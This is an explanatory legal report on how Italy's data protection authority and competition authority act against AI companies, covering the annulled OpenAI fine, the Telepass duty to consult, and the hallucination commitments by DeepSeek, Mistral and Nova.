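# Italy's data protection authority (Garante) and competition authority (AGCM): parallel actions on AI

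## What each authority can do about AI

Two independent Italian authorities act against companies that make or distribute artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali enforces data protection law, and the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato enforces competition and consumer law. Both names contain the word *garante*, roughly "guarantor", so Italians usually call the data protection authority Garante Privacy, or just the Garante, and the competition authority AGCM.

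Garante Privacy and AGCM's *Protocollo di intesa*, a cooperation agreement of July 2025, sets out both authorities' mandates. The Garante protects people whose personal data others collect and use. It applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Italian privacy code, and it can order a company to change how it handles data. The AGCM protects competition under Law 287/1990 and consumers under the Consumer Code (Legislative Decree 206/2005). The Code bans unfair commercial practices, meaning conduct that misleads or pressures consumers, or withholds information they need to decide.

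A chatbot can fall under all three laws because its maker trains it on text full of personal details, sells it to consumers with promises about what it does, and may distribute it through a platform that shuts out rivals. In July 2026 the AGCM's president listed the authority's AI cases for the Italian parliament in *Memoria del Presidente dell’Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (Valentino, 2026). They include consumer cases against three chatbot companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova, over hallucinations, meaning output that is inaccurate, misleading or invented. In June 2026 the AGCM also opened a case against Microsoft over a price rise for its Microsoft 365 subscription. It suspects that Microsoft informed customers piecemeal, without making clear that the package now included the AI services Copilot and Designer. Under competition law, the AGCM investigated Meta for keeping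 rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

The table compares the three laws. Commitments are promises by a company that an authority makes binding, closing the case without finding an infringement.

| Law and authority | Who is protected | What the authority must prove | Urgent powers | Can commitments close a case? | Maximum fine | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (Garante) | Individuals whose data a company processes | Breach of a GDPR duty and, for a fine, intent or negligence. The company must be able to show that it followed the basic principles | Limitation order, which restricts or stops data processing | No. A company can end the dispute by obeying the order and paying half the fine within the time for appeal | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; half those ceilings for lesser breaches | Ordinary court, then the Court of Cassation on points of law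 |
| Consumer Code (AGCM) | Consumers and very small businesses | A practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions | Provisional suspension of the practice | Yes, unless the practice is manifestly unfair and serious | €10 million; 4% of turnover in the countries concerned if the case is part of a coordinated EU action | Lazio regional administrative court, then the Council of State |
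| Competition law (AGCM) | Competition in the market, and through it customers and rivals | For abuse of dominance: a dominant position, and conduct capable of restricting competition | Interim measures, if an infringement looks likely and competition risks serious and irreparable harm | Yes | 10% of worldwide annual turnover | Lazio regional administrative court, then the Council of State |

A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €2 billion under the GDPR and €5 billion under competition law, but only €10 million in an ordinary consumer case. The AGCM closed all three of its hallucination cases with commitments. Because the maximum consumer fine is so low, a binding promise to inform users probably helps them more than a fine would have.

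The two authorities must also prove different things. The AGCM must show that a practice could affect what people decide to buy or use, though it does not have to find a consumer who was misled. Under the rules the Garante enforces, a company that cannot name a legal basis for using personal data is in breach even if no user would have behaved differently.

Appeals against the two authorities go to different courts because Italian law treats data protection as an individual right. Ordinary courts decide disputes over such rights, while administrative courts review how public bodies use their powers. When OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, challenged a fine from the Garante, a single judge in the Rome court's section for personal rights and immigration decided the case. Appeals against the AGCM all go to one administrative court, where panels of judges who know the authority's work well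 hear them. The losing side can then appeal to the Council of State, which can rehear the whole case, including the facts. An ordinary court's ruling on a Garante decision can be appealed only to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law.

The bigger problem for a company that faces both authorities is that no Italian court can settle a disagreement between the ordinary and administrative courts. The Court of Cassation can overturn the Council of State for exceeding its jurisdiction, but not for misreading the GDPR or the Consumer Code. If the ordinary courts find a privacy notice clear enough and the administrative courts find that it misleads consumers, both rulings can stand, at least until a judge refers the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Even the AGCM's duty to consult the Garante, at issue in the Telepass case, is enforced by the administrative courts, which do not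 review the Garante's decisions.

### The Garante's record on generative AI

The Garante's first target was Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, largely because of the risks to minors, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. On 11 April the Garante set out the measures it wanted in return for suspending the ban, including an information campaign in the Italian media, and ChatGPT came back at the end of the month. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had not reported the breach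 to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had informed people poorly, had no system for checking users' ages and had not run the campaign ordered in 2023. In all of 2025 the Garante collected just over €37 million in fines, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*.

In 2025 the Garante turned to companies with no obvious base in Europe. Early in the year it issued a limitation order against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. In October it issued a provisional one against a British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images from photographs of clothed people. It also formally warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making and spreading deepfakes of someone without consent can seriously breach data protection law. The effect of such orders depends on the company's willingness to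 comply, and the Garante has few means of compelling a company based in the British Virgin Islands.

### The one-stop shop and the annulled fine

On 18 March 2026, in judgment 4153/2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had the competence to adopt it.

The reason is the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company processes data in a way that affects people in several member states, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment leads the case, and the other authorities cooperate with it. The rule doesn't cover a company with no EU establishment, because there is no country whose authority could lead. Article 3 of the GDPR still applies to such a company if it offers services to people in the EU, so each national authority can act against it on its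 own territory, and it may face a separate investigation in every member state. If it opens a real establishment in one of them, it gets a single lead authority.

OpenAI gained a recognised establishment in Ireland while the Garante was investigating it. The company set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. The Garante notified its formal charges on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish data protection authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment for GDPR purposes. The Garante then sent the Irish authority the files on violations that were still going on, and kept those on violations it regarded as complete before 15 February.

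The Tribunale di Roma rejected that division. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to the Board, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless an authority has already taken a final decision. The court held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have handed over all of it in February.

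The Garante argued that the Board's opinion covered only continuing violations. The Board had written that the question arises "mainly" with these, and the court took this to mean that they were the most frequent cases and that the rule also covered completed violations. The court added that if competence depended on whether a violation was complete, a judge would have to examine the merits before knowing which authority could decide them, and one case could be split between countries. OpenAI's case had been split this way. The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an offence governs it. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law.

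This part of the reasoning is persuasive, though it relies heavily on an opinion that the court classed as soft law. It also allows a company under investigation to move its case to another country by setting up there before the authority decides. A passage near the end is harder to follow. As further support, the court cited two Court of Cassation rulings in which the Garante's power to impose sanctions depended on an Italian company or a stable organisation in Italy, and noted that OpenAI had neither. Taken literally, that would also prevent the Garante from sanctioning companies with no European base. This result is hard to reconcile with Article 3 and with the court's view that the Garante had lawfully opened the case.

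Because the court accepted this first ground of appeal, it did not examine the other nine or decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this last point after the full reasons came out in late May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned the size of the fine but called the findings "difficult to contest on the merits". The Garante could appeal the judgment only to the Court of Cassation. It has "temporarily removed" the text of its decision because of the judgment, according to a notice on the page that used to carry it, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The word "temporarily" may hint at a challenge, but the notice mentions none.

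The Garante can still act in some cases against companies that have their European base outside Italy. It can handle a matter that substantially affects only people in Italy, or one that the lead authority declines. It can also take urgent provisional measures, which last at most three months. It could therefore still impose a quick block like the one of March 2023, but if the company has its main establishment in Ireland, the Irish authority would normally decide whether to fine it years later for the same conduct. The AGCM does not face this limit in its consumer cases, because the Consumer Code has no lead-authority rule, but the European Commission can take over its competition cases.

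### Who enforces the AI Act in Italy

Neither authority has general responsibility for the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Member states choose their own supervisors, and Italy chose two government agencies in Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the digital agency AgID accredits and monitors the bodies that check whether AI systems comply. The cybersecurity agency ACN supervises the market and imposes sanctions. The financial regulators continue to supervise their own sectors. The law leaves intact the powers of the Garante and of AGCOM, the communications authority, which coordinates enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy. The philosopher of technology Numerico (2026), in *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti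 sull’atto del Governo n. 421*, objected before a parliamentary committee that neither agency is autonomous from the government.

According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, the government's decree putting these roles into practice, Legislative Decree 179/2026, entered into force on 23 October 2026. It confirms the Garante as a market surveillance authority for the fields in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. These fields cover high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for such purposes. They do not normally include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the Garante still depends on the GDPR to act against chatbot companies.

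The Garante had approved the draft decree in July, with conditions. In its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), it asked for the power to issue guidelines in its own fields and for a role in the official testing programme for new AI systems whenever a project involves personal data. It also warned that its budget was too small for the work.

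The draft did not make the AGCM a market surveillance authority, and the AGCM did not ask to be one. Valentino asked parliament only to let the AGCM attend the committee that coordinates the AI authorities when a discussion touches the AGCM's work. The draft let the financial regulators attend on that basis and expressly preserved the powers of the Garante and AGCOM, but did not mention the AGCM. A place on the committee would let the AGCM learn earlier what the other authorities are planning, but would not give it any power to enforce the AI Act.

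## Telepass and the duty to consult the other authority

Telepass, an Italian company best known for electronic motorway tolls, also let its customers get quotes for compulsory car insurance and buy a policy through its app. On 9 March 2021 the AGCM fined Telepass and Telepass Broker, a company in the same group, €2 million for an unfair commercial practice and ordered them to stop it. An association of insurance agents, ANAPA, had complained.

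The fullest account of the case is in the Corte di Cassazione's order no. 21030 (2026), which ended it. The AGCM's first objection was that when a customer asked for a quote, the insurers passed data about that customer to Telepass, which used it commercially, and customers could discover this only by reading the privacy notice. If a customer did not take out the policy, the companies kept the data for 15 days. For marketing, they kept it for 13 months after the relationship ended, unless the customer objected. The AGCM's second objection, which had little to do with data, was that Telepass presented one quote as the "best" without explaining how it had chosen it.

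On 9 February 2021, before deciding the case, the AGCM asked AGCOM and IVASS, the insurance regulator, for their opinions, according to its decision, *PS11710*. Both replied in less than four weeks. The AGCM did not write to the Garante.

Telepass lost its first appeal in January 2023, when the Lazio regional administrative court held that the link with the privacy notice was only incidental. A year later, in judgment 497/2024, the Council of State annulled the AGCM's entire decision, including the part about the "best" quote. The AGCM had argued that its field and the Garante's were separate. The Council replied that this could not rule out cooperation in a case so closely tied to data processing, and that the failure to involve the Garante made the final decision unlawful. The Council did not find that Telepass had informed its customers properly.

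The AGCM appealed to the Court of Cassation, where the Garante sided with Telepass. Because that court can overturn the Council of State only for exceeding its jurisdiction, the AGCM had to argue that the Council had invented a procedural rule that only the legislature could make. The court rejected the appeal on 21 June 2026. It held that the Council had interpreted existing law, and that even a serious error of interpretation would have been outside the court's review. It also defended the Council's interpretation at length.

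The lawyer Sarzana (2026), in *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*, reads the order as confirming a rule for every AGCM investigation that involves personal data. In practice this is probably right, since the Council of State hears the final appeal in such cases and has already adopted the rule. But the Corte di Cassazione decided only that the Council was entitled to adopt it.

### When a competition authority may apply the GDPR

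Both Italian courts relied on *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 July 2023. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had objected to Facebook's terms of use. People could use the network only if they accepted the processing of their data, and the terms allowed some processing without valid consent. A German court asked whether a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR.

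The GDPR regulates cooperation among data protection authorities, but not between them and competition authorities. The Court of Justice filled the gap with the principle of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the EU and its member states must assist each other in carrying out the treaties. The Corte di Cassazione sets out the resulting procedure in detail:

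1. A competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance.
2. It must first check whether the competent data protection authority, the lead authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It may not contradict such a ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
3. It must consult the data protection authority if it has doubts about the scope of an earlier decision, or if that authority is already examining the conduct. It must also do so if nobody is investigating and it believes that the company is breaching the GDPR. Part of the purpose is to settle whether it should wait for the other authority's decision.
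4. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. It shares information that could resolve the doubts, or indicates whether it intends to open a case.
5. If it doesn't reply in time, or has no objection, the competition authority may go ahead on its own.

For an Italian company such as Telepass, the authority to consult is the Garante. Many AI and platform companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the AGCM may also have to consult the Irish data protection authority in cases involving them.

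In May 2024, four months after the Telepass judgment, the AGCM fined Meta under the Consumer Code, according to *Dall’ibridazione regolatoria alla leale collaborazione* by the EU law scholar Crespi. Meta had not immediately told Instagram users that it would use their data for commercial purposes, and had not told Facebook and Instagram users how to contest the suspension of their accounts. The AGCM had asked for AGCOM's opinion on 9 April 2024, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 110/24/CONS* (2024), which appears to concern the same case.

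### From competition law to consumer law

The AGCM argued that the Court of Justice's procedure applied only to abuse of dominance. The Corte di Cassazione answered that the underlying principle covers any case in which another authority's action overlaps with data protection. This is easy to accept, because the rules on unfair commercial practices come from an EU directive and Article 4(3) does not confine sincere cooperation to competition law.

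The harder question is when the duty should arise. In the German case, the competition authority had itself examined whether Facebook complied with the GDPR. In Telepass, the AGCM instead examined whether consumers would understand what happened to their data. A privacy notice can contain everything the GDPR requires and still mislead people if they see it too late. The Council of State came close to this point in judgment 9614 of 2 December 2024. It held, as Italia Oggi (2024) reported, that a company commits a misleading commercial practice if it scatters information about data use across a maze of links. On this view, the Consumer Code adds to the protection the GDPR provides.

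If the two assessments are separate, a consumer decision is less likely to produce a conflicting interpretation of the GDPR, which is the danger the Court of Justice wanted to avoid. There is still a good practical reason to consult, because both authorities may tell a company how to word the same screen, and the company needs to be able to follow both instructions. But the Italian duty is much broader than the original. It arises whenever an authority rules on conduct that touches the protection of personal data, which includes a large share of consumer cases against online services.

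The AGCM's complaint about judge-made law had some merit. According to the legal scholar Cappai (2025), courts derived the duty from a general principle, in an area that legislation had left open. He asks whether a new, "cooperative" kind of legality is emerging, though he admits that the phrase is close to provocative. In March 2021, more than two years before the Court of Justice ruled, no judgment or statute explicitly required the AGCM to consult the Garante.

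### Article 27(1-bis) of the Consumer Code

The AGCM based its main argument on Article 27(1-bis), which gives it exclusive power over unfair commercial practices even in regulated sectors. Before deciding, the AGCM must obtain the opinion of the "competent regulatory authority". Regulators can still act against breaches of their own rules that do not amount to unfair practices. Italy added the provision in 2014 to end an infringement procedure the European Commission opened over conflicts of competence and gaps in enforcement.

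The Court of Justice considered this division of powers in 2018, in joined cases C-54/17 and C-55/17, about SIM cards that Wind Tre and Vodafone had sold with paid services already activated. It accepted that Italy could leave such conduct to the AGCM instead of the telecoms regulator. However, special EU rules prevail over the general consumer rules where the two conflict. They conflict only if the special rules impose obligations that a company cannot reconcile with the general ones. The duties to inform people under the GDPR and the Consumer Code will rarely conflict in this way, since a company can usually satisfy both by giving more information earlier.

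The AGCM argued that "regulatory authority" meant the regulator of a particular sector, such as energy, banking or insurance, and that data protection is not a sector. The Corte di Cassazione found the wording broad enough to include the Garante and saw no support for the narrower reading in the preparatory documents. This is one of the weaker parts of the order, because the passage it quotes from the government's explanatory report refers repeatedly to *Autorità di settore* (sector authorities), which fits the AGCM's reading better.

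If the Garante were a regulator under Article 27(1-bis), the AGCM's exclusive power over unfair practices would also stop the Garante from acting against a misleading privacy notice that amounted to an unfair practice. But an Italian statute cannot take away powers that the GDPR gives the Garante. Sincere cooperation is a safer basis for the duty, because it requires the AGCM to consult the Garante without transferring powers between the authorities. The Council of State reached its result without expressly citing Article 27(1-bis).

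### The 2025 protocol

In July 2025, with the Telepass appeal still pending, Garante Privacy and AGCM signed their cooperation agreement. They agreed to coordinate cases involving personal data, where appropriate even before either opens a formal investigation. An authority that comes across a possible breach of the other's rules reports it. A technical committee of the heads of the relevant offices, or their delegates, meets whenever either authority proposes it to consider questions that need joint treatment. The two can also conduct joint inspections with help from specialised units of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. The agreement lasts three years and renews automatically unless the parties decide otherwise.

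Under Article 2 of the protocol, the authorities consult each other during their investigations "where deemed necessary". The authority that requests consultation may adopt its decision thirty days after the other receives the request. The protocol does not specify who decides whether consultation is necessary, but presumably the authority running the case does. Since the ruling of June 2026, the AGCM can hardly treat consultation as optional when a company's use of personal data is central to the case.

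The thirty-day limit is useful because it defines the Court of Justice's "reasonable time" in days. It would have caused the AGCM little delay in the Telepass case, where AGCOM and IVASS both replied within thirty days. However, it does not resolve the harder case in which the Garante replies on day 20 that it wants to investigate first. Under the protocol, the AGCM could adopt its decision ten days later, but under *Meta Platforms* it would have to consider whether to wait.

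There is little public evidence so far that the two authorities have used the protocol. The AGCM's *Relazione annuale sull'attività svolta* (2026) describes several cases about user data. LinkedIn and Pinterest promised to tell people on the first registration screen that they use data to finance their services. The AGCM fined Poste Italiane, the postal and financial services group, €4 million because its BancoPosta and PostePay apps for Android stopped working unless users granted access to data on their phones. The AGCM's accounts of these cases mention neither the Garante nor the protocol.

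Telemarketing is perhaps the more telling example, because both authorities worked on it in 2025. The AGCM fined six call-centre companies a total of €520,000 for misleading people about energy and telephone contracts. The press summary of the Garante's work that year describes heavy fines against telemarketers, especially in the energy sector, mostly for using people's data without consent. Neither account mentions the other authority's work. The authorities may still have consulted each other, since short summaries can leave out routine contacts, but the omission suggests that they did not consider cooperation important to report.

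Crespi welcomes the protocol as a way of making cooperation more operational and suggests it as a model for the AGCM's relations with other authorities, but doubts that it can resolve every difficulty. She wrote in early 2026, before the final Telepass ruling. Her article grew out of a conference that her university department organised with the AGCM and others, and is generally favourable to the AGCM's work.

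Crespi identifies timing as one obstacle. Some procedures, such as merger control, have strict deadlines, so the authority running them cannot wait for another authority to finish its own case. Her example is Meta's "pay or consent" model, which made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. The European Commission consulted the Irish data protection authority and decided in April 2025 that the model breached the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. The Irish authority's own GDPR case was still at an early stage when it was consulted, and it had not reached a final decision when Crespi wrote. She thinks it plausible that the Commission received an incomplete answer. The AGCM could face the same problem after thirty days, because the Garante may have little to tell it if it has only just opened a case.

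Confidential evidence is the other, probably more serious, obstacle. Official secrecy, business secrets and data protection law restrict what an authority can pass on, and EU law mostly provides for exchanges between authorities in the same field. Crespi warns that without an explicit legal basis, authorities may share only general or anonymised information, which is of little use as evidence. She says the Garante and the AGCM send each other the case file when either finds a breach of the other's rules, but their protocol only commits them to report such cases and keep what they learn confidential. An agreement between two authorities also cannot override statutory secrecy rules.

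In *Il dovere di leale collaborazione istituzionale nei rapporti tra autorità indipendenti*, Cappai and Occhiuzzi (2026) see the same weakness across EU digital law, which has many overlapping rules but lacks adequate tools for coordination. Crespi points to Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and France, which have set up bodies that bring together several digital regulators. The Italian protocol involves only two authorities, so it would not help with a case that also concerned AGCOM.

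### Two penalties for the same facts

Consultation also affects whether both authorities can fine the same company. Under the double punishment rule, or *ne bis in idem*, nobody should be tried or punished again for the same facts once a first decision is final. The rule can cover administrative fines if they are severe enough to count as punishment. EU law allows exceptions, which the Court of Justice defined in *Volkswagen* (C-27/22) on 14 September 2023. In that case, German prosecutors and the AGCM had both penalised Volkswagen over diesel cars with software that falsified emissions tests.

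As Crespi reports, the Court allowed a second set of proceedings or penalties on three conditions:

- The combined burden on the company must not be excessive.
- Clear and precise rules must make it possible to predict which conduct can lead to both.
- The proceedings must be sufficiently coordinated and close together in time.

The Court insisted that authorities in different countries meet the third condition, even though they would find it harder. It did not require a formal coordination mechanism.

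On 17 May 2024 the Council of State applied these conditions in judgment 4402/2024, on how Sky had sold packages of Serie A football matches. The AGCM and AGCOM had both taken decisions against Sky. The Council found no breach of the double punishment rule, because the system ensured enough coordination to avoid an excessive burden and keep the total penalty in proportion to the offence. The Consumer Code expressly provides for AGCOM's opinion in certain cases but does not name the Garante. If the AGCM and the Garante both fine a company, they will therefore probably have to rely more on how they coordinated in practice.

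Suppose an Italian company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion hides from new users that it sells their data to advertisers. The maximum fine would be €40 million under the GDPR and normally €10 million under the Consumer Code. In a coordinated EU action, the Consumer Code maximum could also reach €40 million if the company made all its sales in the countries concerned. Competition law would allow a fine of up to €100 million, but only for an abuse of dominance, which requires more than misinforming users.

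In an ordinary case, the Garante and the AGCM could impose at most €50 million between them, or 5% of turnover, but they could not simply add the two maximum fines. If the Garante had already imposed €40 million, the AGCM would have to take that into account and explain why a further penalty was proportionate. The company could hardly call the second case unpredictable, because the Council of State has held that the Consumer Code applies alongside the GDPR to information about data use.

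The outcome would probably depend on whether the two authorities coordinated. If the AGCM consulted the Garante early and the two cases ran within a few months of each other, the Sky judgment suggests that both fines could stand. If the AGCM opened its case three years after the Garante's fine became final and never consulted it, the company would have a strong argument under *Volkswagen*. It might not need it, because under the Telepass ruling the failure to consult would be enough to annul the AGCM's decision.

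The outcome could differ if the authorities punished different conduct. For example, the Garante might fine the company for selling data without a legal basis, and the AGCM might fine it for a misleading registration page. The facts would overlap only in part, so the company would find it harder to invoke the rule against double punishment. The AGCM would still have to consult the Garante, because the registration page concerned the use of personal data.

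## DeepSeek: a data order and a consumer case against the same chatbot

In early 2025 both authorities opened cases about DeepSeek, a chatbot from two Chinese companies, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. Millions of people downloaded it within days that January. The Garante examined what the companies did with personal data, while the AGCM examined what they told users about wrong answers.

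### The Garante's order

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what DeepSeek used to train its model, according to Garante Privacy's press release *IA* (2025). If the company had scraped personal data from the web, it had to explain how it informed the people concerned, including those who had never registered. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply.

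DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante considered this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante Privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) and issued its limitation order on 30 January.

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the app had gone from the stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, and existing users could log in normally. The Garante concluded that the company was offering its service to people in Italy, so Article 3 of the GDPR applied. Its reasoning is brief for a debatable point, because under the GDPR's preamble the fact that people in the EU can reach a website does not by itself show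 an intention to serve them. The conclusion is easier to accept because DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian stores until that week.

The Garante found that DeepSeek's privacy policy existed only in English, left out required information and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. These gaps made it harder for people to exercise their rights. DeepSeek failed to cooperate with the Garante and had no representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of many companies without an establishment there.

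The last ground, storage in China, is the least well explained. The Garante held that the storage violated the GDPR's security rules but did not say what was insecure about it. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, still consider this approach more precise than that of Berlin's data protection authority, which treated the storage as an unlawful transfer of data. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users in the EU is not making a transfer in the legal sense.

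The Garante imposed the limitation two days after its first questions and left the investigation open. It still called the limitation "definitive", so the order has no expiry date. A company that disobeys the order risks a criminal penalty as well as a GDPR fine.

### What became of the order

Christakis and Raj described the order as still in force on 29 January 2026. In July 2026 the Garante mentioned the order in the press summary of its 2025 work, but did not report lifting it or finishing the investigation. The investigation may still be open.

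By then DeepSeek had answered several of the objections, at least on paper. It appointed an EU representative in late May 2025. By December its privacy policy had a section for European users that gave a legal basis for each purpose of data processing, listed users' rights and stated that DeepSeek stored data in China. The Garante therefore had good reason to review the order, though perhaps not to lift it, since the data were still in China.

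DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on 15 February 2025 at the request of the country's privacy authority, and resumed them on 28 April after accepting a list of corrections. The Garante's order contains no such list, and the Garante set no public conditions for DeepSeek's return. When it banned ChatGPT in 2023, it told OpenAI within two weeks what it would have to do to return.

The order also had little visible effect on access. DeepSeek had removed the app before the Garante issued the order. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that some weeks later people who had already downloaded the app could still use it, and anyone could use the website. The Garante had written to Aiip, an association of internet providers that does not include the largest ones, to point out the violation. It could not demand a block, because Italian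 law allowed blocks for pirated content and illegal betting but not for data protection breaches. The Garante therefore hoped to work with the communications authority, AGCOM, which had a few more tools, and it was considering asking parliament for a new law.

The best evidence that the website stayed open comes from the AGCM. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, its officials asked DeepSeek questions and recorded the answers.

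### The AGCM's case over hallucinations

The AGCM opened its case, PS12942, on 2 April 2025. According to DeepSeek's commitments form, *Formulario impegni* (2025), the authority tried to notify the company, received no response and published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June instead. DeepSeek asked to see the case file in late August. In September it attended a hearing and offered commitments through lawyers in Milan.

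The chat window had carried one general notice that the answers were AI-generated and "for reference only". AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025) quotes the AGCM's objections at length. The AGCM considered the phrase too vague to tell an average consumer that the chatbot might invent things, and noted that the notice stayed in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home page and the sign-up and login pages had no warning. The terms of use said that answers could contain errors, but only in English and behind a link at the bottom of the home page.

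The AGCM said that choosing DeepSeek over a rival is a commercial decision even though the chatbot is free, and that people make this decision wrongly if they believe they can fully rely on its answers. They may then make decisions about their health, money or legal problems based on the same mistaken belief.

DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, that it already worked to reduce them and that its notices were sufficient. The AGCM never ruled on this defence. In its decision of 16 December 2025, AGCM (2025) closed the case with four commitments. DeepSeek undertook to:

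- show permanent warnings in Italian below the box where users type and on the sign-up page, telling them always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies;
- add a further warning in Italian to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- publish its full terms of use in Italian, with links from the sign-up page and the permanent warning in the chat;
- improve its models so that they hallucinate less.

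The new warnings are clearly better than the old notice. But the warning text mentions only inaccuracies (*inesattezze*), and chatbots also invent things. A user who reads it may expect a wrong date but not an invented court ruling.

DeepSeek had 90 days from the decision, until mid-March 2026, to carry out the commitments, which have no end date. It had to report to the AGCM within 120 days of being notified. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, the AGCM can reopen the case and impose a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. The AGCM can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. Collecting a fine would be difficult, since DeepSeek told the AGCM that it has no offices or establishments outside China.

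### Which commitments can be checked

Anyone who opens the website can check the permanent warnings and the Italian terms. The warnings on sensitive subjects are harder to check. An official could ask a hundred medical, legal and financial questions and count the answers that include a warning, but the commitments give these fields only as examples, and it is unclear whether a question about a child's diet would also be treated as sensitive.

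The technical commitment is much weaker. DeepSeek said it filters out low-quality data before training. Afterwards, it refines the model using specially written questions and answers, along with a reward model that scores answers and penalises hallucinations. The chatbot can also search the web and prioritise authoritative sources. The document sets no target hallucination rate, baseline or test. DeepSeek also described much of the work as already done, including the adjusted reward model and the web search. It could therefore report that it had kept the commitment even if the chatbot hallucinated as often as before.

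The AGCM praised the technical work as an experiment in the self-correction of AI models, but considered the information measures enough on their own to meet its objections. It was probably right to rely on those measures, because a consumer authority can judge whether a sentence on a screen is clear, but would need an agreed set of questions and repeated tests of each new model to verify a fall in hallucinations. It could at least have asked DeepSeek to publish results on one such set.

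DeepSeek also promised to train its staff in Italian consumer law, which the AGCM did not list among the measures in its decision.

The main sign of compliance is the AGCM's press release of 30 April 2026, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*. In it, the AGCM announced that permanent disclaimers "have therefore been added" below the chat windows of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova. It did not mention any tests of its own, and it published the decisions and commitments with the release but no compliance reports. About the technical work, it repeated only that DeepSeek had agreed to invest.

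### Mistral and Nova

Mistral, a French company, makes the chatbot Le Chat. The AGCM opened case PS12968 against it on 3 June 2025 with the same objection about hallucinations. Much as DeepSeek had argued to the Garante, Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not apply to Le Chat before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting the service in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad (AGCM, 2026). Italians could use Le Chat before then, but Mistral said it was not targeting them and cited the lack of Italian terms as proof. If the argument were right, a company could avoid the duty to inform Italians by not translating anything. The AGCM did not have to decide the point, because it accepted commitments and closed the case on 17 February 2026.

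Mistral also argued that everybody knows AI systems can hallucinate, but it agreed to a permanent Italian warning that Le Chat can make mistakes and to fuller terms of use in Italian. By December 2025 it had carried out all its commitments except translating its whole website, which it had four months from the decision to do. Unlike DeepSeek, it did not promise to reduce hallucinations.

The case against Nova, PS12973, was closer to an ordinary consumer dispute because Nova sells subscriptions. The app, from the Turkish company ScaleUp, gives users access to chatbots made by other companies. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) again quotes the AGCM's charges, which were that Nova had no warning about hallucinations, even in its terms, and was unclear about which AI systems customers would get and what a subscription added to their free versions. Nova agreed to explain that it provides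 a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. That explanation is probably more useful to someone about to pay than the warning about hallucinations.

### AGCOM's refusal

Because these practices took place on the internet, the AGCM had to ask AGCOM for an opinion before each decision. AGCOM refused to give one in all three cases. In its view, the companies' conduct fell under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which AGCOM enforces, and it reserved the right to act.

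The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry or store other people's content. According to recital 119 of the AI Act, AI systems may be provided as intermediary services, for example when a chatbot searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge. AGCOM relied on this recital to class DeepSeek as a search engine based on generative AI, because it has a search button and produces one answer from many sources.

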